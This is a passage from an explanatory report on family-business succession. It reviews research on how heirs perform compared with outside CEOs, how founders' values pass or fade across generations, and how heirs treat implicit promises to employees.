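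They suggest that the option of adoption raises the average ability of the blood heirs who do take over, because families can replace the least able sons. To see how large this effect might be, suppose many founders like the invented one have one child each, with an expected ability of 1.20. Replacing the weakest tenth of these children would raise the average among the rest to 1.38, and replacing the weakest half would raise it to 1.93, without any child becoming more able.

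A son who knows that his father could adopt a rival may also work harder, which would counter the problem Carnegie described. Professional managers have a reason to work harder too, since one of them might be adopted. Replacing weak sons and motivating the others would both improve the results of blood heirs, so the Japanese evidence can't show how much each contributes.

In an earlier version of the paper, Mehrotra and colleagues used family structure as a source of instruments and concluded that adopted heirs caused the better performance. These instruments may be unreliable, because family structure can also affect how parents prepare their children. Domnisoru and Miller found that Finnish parents who seemed to prefer sons trained their sons and daughters differently. Japan also differs from America and Denmark in many other ways, so adoption may not explain the whole contrast.

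Adoption can also hurt the family. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an ethnographer who described a mother in great distress at seeing her son passed over, and daughters assigned to loveless marriages. Families who feel strongly about this may settle for a blood heir who is good enough. In most other countries adult adoption is extremely rare, though a son-in-law is sometimes an option. Seven of the American heirs had married into the family. They did slightly better than the other heirs, but seven cases are too few to support a conclusion.

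### Careers spent inside the family firm

Kustec and colleagues offer a different explanation, that many heirs have seen only one way to run a company. They define an inside heir as a family successor who worked full-time at the firm or sat on its board at least three years before the handover, and call all other family successors outside heirs. About three-quarters of the Norwegian heirs were inside heirs, and at least 45% of these had never had a full-time job anywhere else.

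Among the sons of founders and CEOs, the average inside son became CEO at 38, after nearly ten years at the firm. The average outside son left the family firm at about 27, worked for three other employers and came back as CEO at 35. So an "outside" son often knew the business from having worked there, but had spent several years away from it.

Compared with similar firms that had not yet changed CEO, performance improved after outside heirs took over but stayed the same or got worse after inside heirs did. The difference between the two kinds of heir was larger than the overall difference between family and unrelated CEOs, so inside heirs account for the entire Norwegian shortfall.

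The inside heirs still did worse when Kustec and colleagues compared only sons, and then only firstborn sons. A small pool of candidates could have produced the original result, because more of the inside heirs were sons and a CEO has only a few sons. But every family has at most one firstborn son, so the pool is the same size for both groups in the last comparison. A small pool therefore can't explain why one group of firstborn sons did worse than the other, though it could still explain part of the gap between heirs and outsiders elsewhere.

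The team also tested several other explanations:

- **Education and experience as CEO.** Outside heirs had more of both, but adjusting for them did not change the gap.
- **A parent who stays on.** The gap was the same after adjusting for whether the outgoing CEO kept a formal role on the board.
- **Good timing.** Outside heirs might come back only when the firm is about to grow. They still did better in a small group of cases where the outgoing CEO's death had set the date of the handover.

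When the team adjusted for the number of outside employers and the share of a career spent elsewhere, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Heirs with outside experience had worked at larger companies than the ones they took over. Once in charge, they expanded the family firm more and borrowed more, and more managers and employees left. This fits the idea that these heirs brought back new ways of working.

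The biggest remaining doubt is that more capable children may be more likely to get good jobs elsewhere, and would do well as CEO even without the outside experience. Kustec and colleagues accept that this is possible, but argue in *Leave the family firm before you lead it* that outside work would still be a useful signal when choosing an heir, even if it partly reflects natural ability.

For the family, though, it matters which explanation is right. If experience elsewhere makes people better managers, a founder with one child can improve the succession by having that child work elsewhere for a few years. If it only shows who was already able, it helps only if the family is willing to choose someone else when the child does poorly.

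A 2020 draft by Kustec and colleagues reported a similar gap between unrelated CEOs hired from inside the firm and those hired from outside, but the 2025 abstract doesn't mention this result. If it holds up, long service in one company may be a problem for any CEO, and heirs may do worse partly because so many of them have worked in one company for a long time.

Outside work also carries a risk for the family, because heirs often decide not to return. Astrachan, Botero and Wittmeyer (2024), who make this point in *Making outside work experience worthwhile*, add that many families require outside work but have no clear plan for bringing the heir back.

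Finnish families also start preparing their children early. Domnisoru and Miller describe succession as a long process that begins with the birth of the first child. Around 43% of the sons of family-firm CEOs in male-dominated industries had worked at the same firm as their fathers before the handover. Even so, only 19% of the sons and 11% of the daughters who became CEO had no experience outside the family firm. Outside experience may help explain why the children of Finnish CEOs did not systematically underperform, although the Norwegian figures count only full-time jobs, so the two countries' figures are not directly comparable.

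Planning may also explain why, in the Finnish firms, other relatives (spouses, siblings, parents and children-in-law) did worse than the CEO's children. The outgoing CEO was 62 or 63 on average when a son or daughter took over but only 45.5 when another relative did, so handovers to other relatives were probably less planned. Siblings and parents are as closely related to the CEO as children are, so regression to the mean gives little reason to expect them to do worse.

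### Heirs and the firms they inherit in Taiwan

An heir's results also depend on the state of the business. Hsu, Yang and Lu (2025), in *Post-Succession Performance of Family Firms and Its Determinants*, compare the heir to a jockey and the firm to a horse. They studied 172 family successions at listed Taiwanese firms between 2000 and 2017, matching each firm with one in the same industry that was similar in size and valuation but had no succession within three years.

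Over the next three years, shares in the succession firms returned 36.5% on average, while shares in the matching firms returned 45.4%. The 8.9-point gap is only weak evidence of a shortfall, since it is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

The gap varied much more with the heir's education than with the firm's earlier profits:

| | Return compared with matching firms over three years (percentage points) |
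|---|---|
| Heirs with an elite master's degree (49 firms) | +9.7 |
| Other heirs (123 firms) | −16.3 |
| Firms with above-average profits for their industry | −6.9 |
| Firms with below-average profits for their industry | −10.7 |

An elite degree here means a master's from one of the world's top 100 universities in a 2021 ranking. The advantage of 9.7 points could be due to chance, but the shortfall of 16.3 points was statistically significant. When Hsu and colleagues analyzed the heir's education and the firm's earlier profits together with other factors, both were associated with better returns. The advantage of an elite education was greater at firms that had already been profitable.

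Some other results resemble those from the Nordic countries. Children and grandchildren did better over three years than nephews, nieces and other relatives. Each year an heir had spent as CEO before becoming chairman was associated with about 4 points of extra return, though more than half had spent none. Heirs with a Western education also did well at firms with a Japanese style of management, where they may have introduced new methods, but there were only 18 of them, so this is weak evidence at best.

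Hsu and colleagues did not compare heirs with newly appointed outsiders, so their results can't show whether an outsider would have done better. They also measured share returns, which may not reflect a weakness investors already expected.

### How much of the gap families could close

In the American data, after both adjustments, heirs trailed unrelated CEOs by 2.05 points of OROA, but heirs from selective colleges trailed them by only 0.46 points. As a rough estimate, more than three-quarters of the gap would have disappeared if every heir had performed as well as the selective-college group. The standard errors imply a 95% range for the remaining gap from a 2.0-point deficit to a 1.1-point advantage for heirs, so better heirs might have closed the gap completely or hardly at all.

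In Norway, the corresponding figure is the whole gap, because outside heirs did as well as unrelated CEOs. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that a family with a weak heir could have had a strong one instead, and many families have no other child willing and able to take over. Such a family can still close the gap by hiring an unrelated CEO.

Being willing to turn down weak heirs therefore probably matters most. This fits the American split by college and the Japanese results, and turning them down would help whether they lacked ability, effort or experience. Training may well help too, but the Norwegian study can't fully separate what heirs learned elsewhere from the ability that got them hired there.

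Choosing a successor carefully matters more if heirs' results vary widely. According to McKinsey research described in Fortune (2026), handovers to relatives created value only 29% of the time. The successful ones improved shareholder returns by 23 percentage points, nearly twice the gain from successful handovers to outside executives. These figures come from a consultancy, and the comparison leaves out failed handovers, so it doesn't show what the average family can expect. Still, the figures suggest that a family has a lot to gain from knowing whether its heir would run the firm well.

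Families may have reasons to keep their children in the firm even if it costs them money. Kustec and colleagues suggest that early involvement makes heirs loyal to the firm's culture, and that inside heirs are more likely to absorb their parents' beliefs about how to run it. If so, years spent elsewhere could make an heir a better manager but less committed to the founder's way of doing things. The Norwegian team measured the heirs' profits and careers but not their beliefs, so the size of that trade-off is unknown.

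## How a founder's values reach the next generation

A founder's values can reach the next generation through the family, as children adopt them growing up, or through the firm, as employees keep working by them after the founder has gone. Researchers have compared the views of parents and children in thousands of ordinary families, but the evidence from family firms is thinner and comes largely from interviews. None of these studies recorded what founders wanted and then tracked how their heirs used their votes in the firm.

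### Perceiving a value and accepting it

The psychologists Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow proposed in 1994 that to take on a parent's value, a child must first perceive it correctly and then accept it. *Transgenerational value transmission in business-owning families* (Kupangwa, Farrington and Venter, 2023) applied this account to seven Black South African business families.

Even in a close family, an heir can misperceive the founder's values. The toolmaker's founder kept an old foundry open for the sake of the town, but the daughter may have thought the reason was cheap castings. In Grusec and Goodnow's account, children are more likely to perceive a value accurately if they pay attention and the parent's message is clear and often repeated. A founder who rarely explains decisions, or who praises the town while moving work elsewhere, makes it harder for the heir to tell what the founder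 values.

An heir can understand a founder's values without accepting them. For example, a daughter may know why the founder keeps a foundry open and still want to close it. Acceptance depends on whether the value seems appropriate to her and feels like her own, so pressure can backfire with a child who prizes independence.

Founders can also misjudge whether a child has accepted their values. According to research that Kupangwa and colleagues cite, adolescents often try out values that differ from their parents' and return toward their parents' values as they take on adult roles. A founder who gives up on a rebellious 17-year-old may be deciding too early. But an heir who knows that the founder can still change the will has a reason to claim to share the founder's values, and the founder may not live to learn whether the heir was sincere.

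Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, measured both steps for American parents' support for a political party, which is much simpler than a founder's aims. They used two surveys in which parents and children gave their own party and the children also said which party they thought their parents supported. The table shows the results for 4,963 mother-child pairs in the first survey and 2,048 in the second.

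| | 1988 survey | 2006–2008 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the mother's party and shared it | 46.5% | 48.8% |
| Knew the mother's party and rejected it | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| Got her party wrong and followed the one they thought she supported | 18.5% | 20.2% |
| Got her party wrong and rejected the one they thought she supported | 11.7% | 13.0% |

In the first survey, about 70% of the children perceived their mother's party correctly, and 67% of those accepted it. Together, these rates imply that about 47% of all the children did both, even though each step succeeded more often than not.

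Nearly one child in five followed a party that they wrongly believed was their mother's. An heir who made the same kind of mistake could be completely loyal and still pursue something the founder never wanted. Misperception and rebellion can also cancel out. If a child thinks their Republican parents are Democrats and rebels by becoming a Republican, a researcher who compares only the parties will conclude that the parents passed theirs on.

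Some of the children who shared their mother's party would have done so without her influence. In the later survey, 42% of the children were Democrats, 31% were Republicans and 27% were neither, so two picked at random would agree about 35% of the time. The 48.8% is therefore an upper limit on how many got their party from their mother by knowing and accepting hers.

Hatemi and Ojeda (2020), in *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization*, tested the two steps again on 4,852 pairs of parents and children from three American studies. According to Hatemi in PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*, on average 28% of the children misperceived their parents' values and 35% rejected the values they perceived. If the two failures were unrelated, about 47% of children would avoid both, a share similar to that in the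 earlier surveys.

A founder's reasons for running a business in a certain way are probably harder for a child to perceive than a parent's party loyalty, which has a name and comes up at every election. But a child who works in the firm has years to watch the founder make decisions.

The evidence is less clear on how parents can pass on their values. Kupangwa and colleagues cite research in which warm relationships made this easier, while rigid, authoritarian parenting created emotional distance and made it harder. Yet in the seven families they studied, authoritarian parenting seemed to help, as did loving relationships and encouragement to be independent. The families also believed that their generations shared the same values. Their belief is weak evidence that they did, because about three in ten of the American children were wrong about their mother's political party.

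### How closely children resemble their parents

*The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2008) used a German household survey to compare more than 3,300 children, aged 25 on average, with both of their parents. Respondents, all over 17, rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and said how far they agreed with three statements about trusting other people.

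The next table gives the German results alongside the American ones for political party. All the figures would be 0 if parents and children were no more alike than strangers. The German figures are lower than simple correlations would be, because they measure how much each parent's answer adds after accounting for the other parent's.

| | Mother | Father |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks (Germany) | 0.17 | 0.16 |
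| Trust in other people (Germany) | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Political party (United States, 1988) | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Political party (United States, 2006–2008) | 0.46 | not measured |

If two German parents were each one standard deviation more willing to take risks than average, their child would be about 0.32 standard deviations more willing than average. For trust, the figure would be 0.40. Together, the parents' answers accounted for only 7% of the variation in children's willingness to take risks and 12% of the variation in their trust, which means many children turned out quite different from their parents.

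The resemblance was also fairly specific. A parent's attitude to risk in driving, for example, best predicted the child's, and the same was true of money, health and careers. This makes it less likely that the resemblance comes only from a shared habit of ticking high or low numbers. The survey answers also seem to reflect real behavior, because in a separate experiment with 450 people, the same question about risk predicted their choices in a lottery with real money.

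Measurement error makes parents and children look less alike than they are. People asked the same question on another day may give a different answer, and these random differences weaken any correlation. If the answers of parents and children are equally reliable, then:

measured correlation = true correlation × reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people. If it were 0.6 (an invented figure), a measured correlation of 0.25 would mean a true correlation of 0.25 / 0.6, or about 0.42.

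Shared surroundings have the opposite effect. Parents and children often live in the same place, and Dohmen and colleagues found that people's attitudes also reflected those of their region. To measure this, they randomly matched children with adults from the same region 500 times. The children always resembled these adults a little, but they resembled their real parents considerably more. The results for real parents hardly changed when the team controlled for region, religion, schooling and income.

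The resemblance in these comparisons could come from genes, imitation or deliberate teaching, and the 2008 paper does not separate these causes. In the published version, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2012) concluded that upbringing plays an important part. An adult whom a Japanese business family adopts as its heir has neither the founder's genes nor a childhood in the founder's home, so the family would have to find someone who already held its values or teach them to an adult.

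Risk and trust are also narrower than what most people mean by values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed a broader questionnaire with 40 short portraits of people, covering ten kinds of value, including power, achievement, tradition and benevolence. *The distance between the religious values of parents and those of children* describes its use with Israeli parents and their young adult children. In a study of 98 East German students and their parents, reported in *Parental Values and Children's Resilience*, the generations were more alike in self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people's welfare, than in self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement. The sample is small, but the finding is a reason not to use a single estimate of parent-child similarity for every value a founder might hold.

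A founder with unusual convictions might pass on values more successfully than the German averages suggest. Ojeda and Hatemi cite Klaus Boehnke and colleagues (2007), who found that parents passed on their values more strongly when the family's values were far from those typical of their society. Kupangwa and colleagues point out, though, that parents have to put more effort into passing on values that the rest of society does not support. A founder who works most evenings may not have much time for this.

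### Values built into the firm

The founder also teaches values at work, and to many more people. The psychologist Edgar Schein argued that founders build their assumptions into a company mainly through everyday decisions. Employees notice what the founder checks on and rewards, whom the founder hires and promotes, and how the founder behaves in a crisis. Schein thought written statements of values matter less and work only when they match these decisions.

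At the toolmaker, the founder might have hired apprentices from the town, promoted supervisors who trained them well, and asked about the foundry at every monthly meeting. After 20 years, most managers would be people who had done well under this system. They might defend the foundry even if the daughter had never understood why it mattered.

Kupangwa, Venter and Farrington (2025), in *Institutional carriers of values*, studied how leaders try to pass on values in seven Black South African family firms with between 10 and 338 employees. Founders ran two of the firms and their children ran the other five. They interviewed 17 people and found that leaders did this by setting an example, holding meetings and social events, displaying objects, rewarding employees and putting policies in writing.

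Some firms found inventive ways to pass on the founder's values. The founder of a logistics company keeps a toy plane and a toy ship in a display cabinet, and has told employees to aim to own real ones even after he is gone. He has also given employees shares through a trust. A laundry business wrote its code of conduct in isiXhosa, the family's language, so that employees who don't read English well could understand it.

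The laundry also shows how easily a founder's methods can lapse. Its team-building events resumed only because the founder's daughter, who now runs the firm, chose to revive them. She told the interviewers that her father used to hold them all the time, and that the firm had just held its first in many years.

Kupangwa and colleagues cite earlier work in which successors preferred to adapt a founder's values instead of copying them. Their own study can't show how much the values changed, because they interviewed a founder at only three of the seven firms and relied on what relatives and employees said about the founder at the other four. Non-family employees had to have been involved with the business for at least five years, so those interviewed were unlikely to be critics, since people who disliked its values may have left. The study describes what leaders did to instill their values but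 did not test whether employees behaved differently as a result.

The larger problem for a founder is that all of these methods depend on whoever is in charge. An heir with enough votes can promote different people, reward different things and rewrite the code of conduct. Managers the founder chose may slow these changes for some years, but they eventually retire. The firm can help teach an heir the founder's values, as Kustec and colleagues suggest happens with heirs who spend their careers there, but it can't keep those values for long if the heir rejects them.

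### Values renegotiated between generations

Relatives who work together for years also influence one another. Luft, Heider and colleagues (2025), in *From transmission to co-creation*, studied this in eight Austrian business families, some of which had run their firms for up to six generations. They interviewed 23 people aged 18 to 83 about what made them proud, how conflicts unfolded and how the family communicated. They sorted the answers using Schwartz's categories and traced who had influenced whom.

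*From 'Passing Down' to 'Building Up'* (Luft, Heider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the younger generation kept some values and reversed others, although the team had expected to find mostly stable values and strategies for handing them on. A wish for power in one generation became a wish for autonomy in the next, and achievement gave way to sustainability. One successor, whose father had never shown them the accounts, made transparency a key principle after taking over.

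In *Family values*, Tarek el Sehity, one of the researchers, gives another example from the same study. The heir to a meat-processing plant objected to slaughtering animals, which led the firm to launch a range of plant-based products. El Sehity describes this as transforming the business while keeping its entrepreneurial vision.

The families worked out such changes by recognizing each other's values as legitimate, arguing about what a value meant in a particular decision, adopting each other's values, or giving an old value a new form. Parents sometimes changed too, after seeing that a child's idea worked.

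Luft and colleagues conclude that families create values together instead of handing them down. The researchers compare a family's values to a plant whose flowers differ but whose roots are the same. When a daughter comes to prize autonomy because her father was domineering, they consider her value connected to his and the change a healthy renewal.

The founder might see it very differently. The father strongly influenced his daughter, but he did not get her to want what he wanted. If the founder of a meat company cared about meat, the plant-based range is a break from his values, however well the business does. Whether the family has kept its values depends on how broadly it describes them, since almost any heir who stays in business can claim to have kept the founder's entrepreneurial spirit.

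The study is good evidence that values can change through contact between the generations, and it shows how. It can't show how often this happens, because eight families are too few and the team did not choose them to represent all business families. The questions may also have encouraged stories of change, since people asked about family conflict will more readily remember a break with a parent than a value nobody questioned.

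The families in the study had all kept their firms for at least two generations, so it excludes families that sold their firms, went bankrupt or split after a quarrel. El Sehity argues that values endure only when each generation reworks them through dialogue and friction. To test this, researchers would need to know how openly the excluded families discussed and argued about their values. If they did so just as openly, that would not explain why the other families kept their firms.

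The interviews also depended on memory. El Sehity's *Multigenerational family firms* reports that values often stayed close to the founder's at first and that the critical changes typically came between the second and third generations. But in a family on its sixth generation, everyone alive knows the founder's own handover only from stories, which may understate the early disagreements.

### What remains after several generations

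Even a fairly close resemblance between parents and children fades quickly when it has to survive several handovers. As with ability, the expected distance from the average shrinks at each step by the correlation between parent and child, r. After n generations:

expected deviation of the descendant = rⁿ × deviation of the founder

The table shows how much of the founder's deviation to expect in later generations. An r of 0.25 is close to the simple correlation between one parent's willingness to take risks and their child's in Germany, and 0.42 is the same figure after the invented correction for measurement error. An r of 0.5 is slightly above the highest American figure for political party.

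| r | Child | Grandchild | Great-grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.42 | 42% | 17.6% | 7.4% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Suppose the toolmaker's founder is two standard deviations above average in concern for the town, which puts them in the top 2.3% of the population, and the parent-child correlation, r, is 0.5. If this concern follows a bell curve, about 12% of the founder's children would care at least as much as the founder. About 4% of the great-grandchildren would, which is not much higher than the 2.3% expected among strangers.

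Only what is unusual about the founder's values fades like this. If most people want to treat employees decently, the great-grandchildren will probably want to as well, whether or not they got that from the founder. Average values can also change, so the heirs move toward the values of their own time rather than the founder's.

Correcting for measurement error matters more over several generations than over one, because the error compounds. Random noise in survey answers makes parents and children look less alike than they are. If the true similarity between parent and child is 0.42, using 0.25 would understate what reaches a great-grandchild by more than a factor of four.

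The formula also assumes that the founder influences later generations only through each parent in turn, that r stays the same, and that the heirs are typical of the founder's descendants. Real families may break these assumptions in ways that slow the decay.

Grandparents may influence their grandchildren directly. Suppose that a person's expected deviation is 0.5 times the parent's plus 0.1 times the grandparent's. The founder's grandchild would then keep 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1, or 35%, of the founder's deviation. The great-grandchild would keep 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 22.5%, nearly twice the 12.5% expected if only parents had an influence. Founders of family firms have unusual opportunities to influence their grandchildren, because a grandchild may join the business while the founder still works there. The German study did not measure grandparents' influence, which can also drive grandchildren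 away.

Marriage between like-minded people also helps parents pass on their values, because the child hears much the same thing from both. Dohmen and colleagues found that German couples resembled each other in their willingness to take risks and to trust others. The resemblance was almost as strong among couples who had married within the past year or so, which suggests that people choose partners like themselves and don't just grow alike.

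In the German figures for risk, each parent contributes about 0.16, so a founder would pass on 16% of their deviation if their spouse were average and 32% if their spouse were exactly like them. If every heir also married someone exactly like themselves, 3.3% would reach the great-grandchildren, compared with 0.4% if every spouse were average. A simple correlation between one parent and a child already includes the usual resemblance between spouses, so only families whose spouses are more alike than usual would pass on more than the table suggests.

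A founder with several children can also choose the one who shares a value most strongly. If r is 0.5 and the founder has three children whose values are otherwise independent, the best match would keep about 87% of the founder's two-standard-deviation lead, compared with 50% for a child chosen at random. This assumes that the founder can tell what the children really think. The firm may also get a less able leader, because if values and ability are unrelated, the closest match has only a one-in-three chance of being the most able of the three. Firstborn children in the German survey were slightly more like their parents in their attitude to risk, so choosing the eldest gives a small advantage in similarity.

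Founders use trusts and family constitutions to set rules that can slow the decay in the firm's conduct without changing what the heirs believe. A rule that the toolmaker must keep a foundry in the town could bind a great-grandchild as firmly as it binds the daughter. But someone has to decide whether a workshop with three employees counts as a foundry, and by the great-grandchild's time that person may care no more about the town than anyone else does.

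## Which of the founder's priorities later generations change and which they keep

Later generations seem less concerned than founders with keeping control in the family, and there is some evidence that they spend less on research. They also seem more likely than outside CEOs to keep unwritten promises to employees. Almost no study measures a founder's values before the handover and the heir's values after it, so researchers have to infer owners' priorities from their firms' behavior, or compare founders with the heirs of other families.

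### Giving up control of the family mill

Researchers use the term socioemotional wealth for what a family values in its firm besides money, such as control, identity and reputation. A founder who turns down a generous offer because the buyer would drop the family's name is protecting this kind of wealth.

The idea comes from *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms* (Gomez-Mejia, Haynes and colleagues, 2007), a study of 1,237 family-owned olive oil mills in southern Spain. Over 54 years, the mills could choose whether to join a cooperative. Joining reduced the risk of failure or disappointing returns, but the family lost control of the mill.

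A family that cared only about money would have had a strong reason to join, because most of its wealth was in a single mill. The team predicted that many families would stay out anyway, and that their resistance would weaken in three stages:

- Resistance would be strongest while the founding family owned and managed the mill.
- It would be weaker once the extended family owned and managed it.
- It would be weakest when the extended family owned the mill but hired managers to run it.

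Gomez-Mejia and colleagues report that the mills' choices matched their predictions. This is some of the best evidence that priorities change after the founder, because it comes from real decisions with a lot at stake, made over half a century, which is long enough for many mills to change hands within the family. The researchers argue that relatives further from the founding family identify less with the mill and have less say in running it, so they give more weight to money.

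The three stages don't match generations exactly, though. A founder's children might hire a manager straight away, while a family in its fifth generation might still run the mill itself. The difference between the last two stages could therefore come from the hired managers rather than the passage of time.

A family's decision can also change without anyone's values changing. Suppose eight cousins own a mill equally and only one of them runs it. Joining the cooperative would give the other seven a safer income, and they would lose little by it, so they might outvote the cousin who runs the mill, even if that cousin is as devoted to its independence as the founder was.

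The researchers also inferred what the founders had wanted from the theory instead of asking. Some founders may have built a mill mainly to give their families a steady living. A grandchild who joined the cooperative would have been doing what those founders wanted.

### From growth to preservation

The management scholars Danny Miller and Isabelle Le Breton-Miller argue that a family's priorities tend to shift over the generations from growing the firm to preserving it. One plausible reason is that a founder often starts with little to lose, while an heir may have a whole inheritance in one company.

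Research spending is one way to test this because it is a bet on future growth. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues cite a 2000 study of listed Canadian companies by Randall Morck and two co-authors. It found that companies controlled by heirs spent less on research and development than others of the same age and size in the same industry.

The Canadian result is consistent with a shift toward preservation, but it doesn't show that the heirs cut anything. Some of the gap may have existed before they took over, as it did in Pérez-González's American data. The rise in patents around Danish family successions is evidence against such a shift.

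Most of the extensive research on caution in family firms can't answer this question. Of the 12 studies of risk that Gomez-Mejia and colleagues summarize, only the Canadian one looks at heirs separately. The others mostly compare family firms with non-family firms. One found that companies controlled by their founding families had less than a third as much debt relative to assets as similar companies whose managers were not relatives. The heirs could have developed the habit of keeping debt low themselves or learned it from the founder.

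The kind of risk an heir avoids also matters. The olive mill study distinguishes performance hazard (the risk of failing or falling short of a target) from venturing risk (the risk of trying something new). A family might accept a higher chance of bankruptcy to stay independent but still refuse to launch a new product.

The toolmaker's daughter could behave in the same way. Suppose she turns down a merger that would make the firm safer, and also turns down a loan to build a second factory. Refusing the merger would look reckless, and refusing the loan would look timid. If the founder had wanted both independence and growth, each for its own sake, she would have kept to the aim of independence and dropped growth. But if the founder had wanted growth only to secure the foundry, refusing to borrow against it might serve that purpose better than expanding would.

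### What founders and heirs say they value

Ruf et al. (2020), in *Back to the Roots*, took the more direct approach of asking owners about their values. They emailed 30,000 German companies in autumn 2018 and received 1,003 usable answers from family members who owned and managed a firm. Each firm was at least ten years old, and the owners ranged from founders to members of the sixth generation or later.

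The owners filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, and the team sorted the answers into four broad groups of values. The owners also rated how far they agreed with statements about five parts of socioemotional wealth. The table shows the correlation between each answer and the generation in charge. A positive number means later generations gave higher ratings.

| | Correlation with generation |
|---|---|
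| **Personal values** | |
| Openness to change (independence, excitement, pleasure) | −0.03 |
| Self-enhancement (power, achievement) | −0.04 |
| Self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature) | −0.02 |
| Conservation (security, conformity, tradition) | +0.07 |
| **Socioemotional wealth** | |
| Family control and influence | +0.05 |
| Identification with the firm | +0.09 |
| Ties to employees, suppliers and the community | +0.03 |
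| Emotional attachment | −0.05 |
| Wish to pass the firm to the next generation | +0.18 |

The personal values of founders and later owners were almost the same on average. Only conservation had a correlation with generation that was unlikely to be due to chance, and it was tiny. A third-generation owner's expected conservation score would be about 0.09 points higher than a founder's on a six-point scale. Owners overall rated independence of thought and action highest of Schwartz's ten values and tradition lowest, which also doesn't fit the image of family firms as guardians of tradition.

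The wish to pass the firm on differed most. The same two-generation step would raise that score by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Someone who received a company from a parent may feel a duty that a founder has never felt, to hand it to a child.

When Ruf et al. adjusted for the owners' values, age and other characteristics, later generations also placed less weight on family control and felt less emotional attachment to the firm. The finding about control is fragile, because without the adjustments later generations placed very slightly more weight on it.

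The German owners' stronger wish for succession seems to conflict with the finding from the Spanish mills, where families grew more willing to give up control. The choice of firms may explain the difference. Ruf et al. included only firms in which the family still owned at least half and the respondent helped to manage. This excluded families that had sold their firms and those that had handed management entirely to outsiders. In Spain, the second group was the most willing to give up control. The owners who remained in the German sample were probably those most committed to keeping the firm in the family.

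The similarity in personal values is only weak evidence that families preserve them, because the founders who answered in 2018 were not the parents or grandparents of the heirs who answered. If half the heirs cared much more about power than their own parents had, and the other half much less, the average could stay the same even though no family had passed on its founder's view. The questionnaire is also too broad to detect many of the changes a founder would care about. Two people can score equally high on concern for others when one wants to keep a foundry open for the town and the other wants to sell it and give the money to a hospital.

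Ruf et al. describe their results as evidence that owners' values influence how family firms behave. Owners who cared more about other people reported closer ties to employees and the community, and owners who put more weight on conservation gave higher ratings to all five parts of socioemotional wealth. But the team measured behavior by owners' agreement with statements, and the same person answered the questions about values and behavior. Values and the other factors in the model together accounted for 8% to 17% of the variation in the answers about behavior. The survey can't show whether an owner's values predict layoffs, investments or sales.

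A stronger study would question founders before they handed over control, ask their heirs the same questions several years later, and compare both sets of answers with how each person used their votes. This would take decades and the cooperation of many private families. Until someone does it, the best substitute is evidence from ordinary families, where parents' and children's attitudes are modestly correlated.

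### Promises to employees

The best evidence of continuity concerns implicit contracts. Suppose the toolmaker's machinists accept lower pay than they could get elsewhere because the founder has never laid anyone off in a slump. This understanding isn't in writing, so the machinists can't enforce it. When the founder retires, they have to guess whether the new CEO will honor it.

Bach and Serrano-Velarde (2015), in *CEO Identity and Labor Contracts*, argue that a family tie between the old CEO and the new one makes such promises more credible. They found that up to 25% fewer employees left or lost their jobs under family successors than under external CEOs, and that wages grew 20% more slowly.

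For example, suppose that under an outsider, 20 of the toolmaker's 200 employees would leave in a year and wages would rise by 5%. Under an heir, about 15 would leave and wages would rise by 4%.

Fewer departures together with smaller raises look more like a form of insurance, in which employees give up some pay for a safer job. Heirs' reluctance to dismiss people would not obviously explain the slower wage growth, and stinginess alone should have led more people to quit.

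Bach and Serrano-Velarde also found that the gap in departures was larger in labor markets with more friction, where workers and jobs are harder to match. A promise of job security is worth more to people who would struggle to find another job, so this finding supports the insurance explanation.

David Sraer and David Thesmar (2007) found a similar pattern in *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms*, a study of about 1,000 French listed companies between 1994 and 2000. Companies run by heirs paid lower wages for workers of similar age and skill, and they protected jobs better from swings in their industries. They also performed better than companies with no controlling shareholder. A firm can therefore keep its promises to workers and stay profitable, since keeping them can attract people who will accept less pay.

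The French result on performance conflicts less with the American and Danish gaps than it may seem to. Those gaps are between heirs and unrelated CEOs, while the French comparison is with companies that had no controlling family. A company run by an heir could outperform the average widely held company and still do worse than it would have under an outsider.

The comparison with external CEOs also leaves out the founder. If ten of the toolmaker's employees had left each year under the founder and 15 left under the daughter, she would have weakened the promise. She would still look like a loyal heir in the data, because she would have 25% fewer departures than the outsider with 20.

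An heir may also keep a promise without sharing the concern behind it. The daughter might care about the machinists as much as her parent did. Or she might have noticed that they work hard for modest pay, or want to avoid an argument with a parent who still lives nearby. In a normal year, all of these motives would lead to the same low turnover, so employment records wouldn't show which one she had. In a deep slump, keeping the promise would cost more than it brought in, and an heir who had kept it only because it was profitable would have a reason to break it.

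### Why a kept promise can look like bad management

Honoring a promise to employees can reduce profits, and researchers may then blame the heir's ability. An earlier paper by Bach and Serrano-Velarde, *The power of dynastic commitment*, suggests that honoring such promises could explain part of the poor performance of family CEOs. Heirs inherit implicit contracts along with the firm, which makes it harder for them to restructure it.

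Scur and Lemos (2019), in *The Ties That Bind*, looked for this in how factories are run. They collected the succession histories of 912 manufacturers in 13 countries in Latin America and Europe, and combined them with data on structured management practices, such as tracking output, setting targets and acting on good or bad results.

Like the Danish team, they used the sex of the outgoing CEO's children as an instrumental variable. Among CEOs with the same number of children, those with at least one son were about 30 percentage points more likely to pass the firm to a relative. Passing it to a family CEO lowered the use of structured practices by 0.96 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a firm that would rank in the middle under an outsider would, under a family CEO, rank below about 83% of firms.

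Having a son changed the choice of CEO in about three times as many families as having a firstborn boy did in Denmark, so the result applies to a broader group of families. But the comparison is more open to bias, because some couples keep having children until they have a boy. A couple who stopped after two daughters may have cared less about having a son than a couple who stopped after a girl and then a boy. If couples who care less about having a son also run their factories differently, the estimate would be biased.

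Scur and Lemos use other research on management practices to calculate that a drop this large would lower productivity by about 10%. They then ask why family CEOs would not adopt practices that seem profitable.

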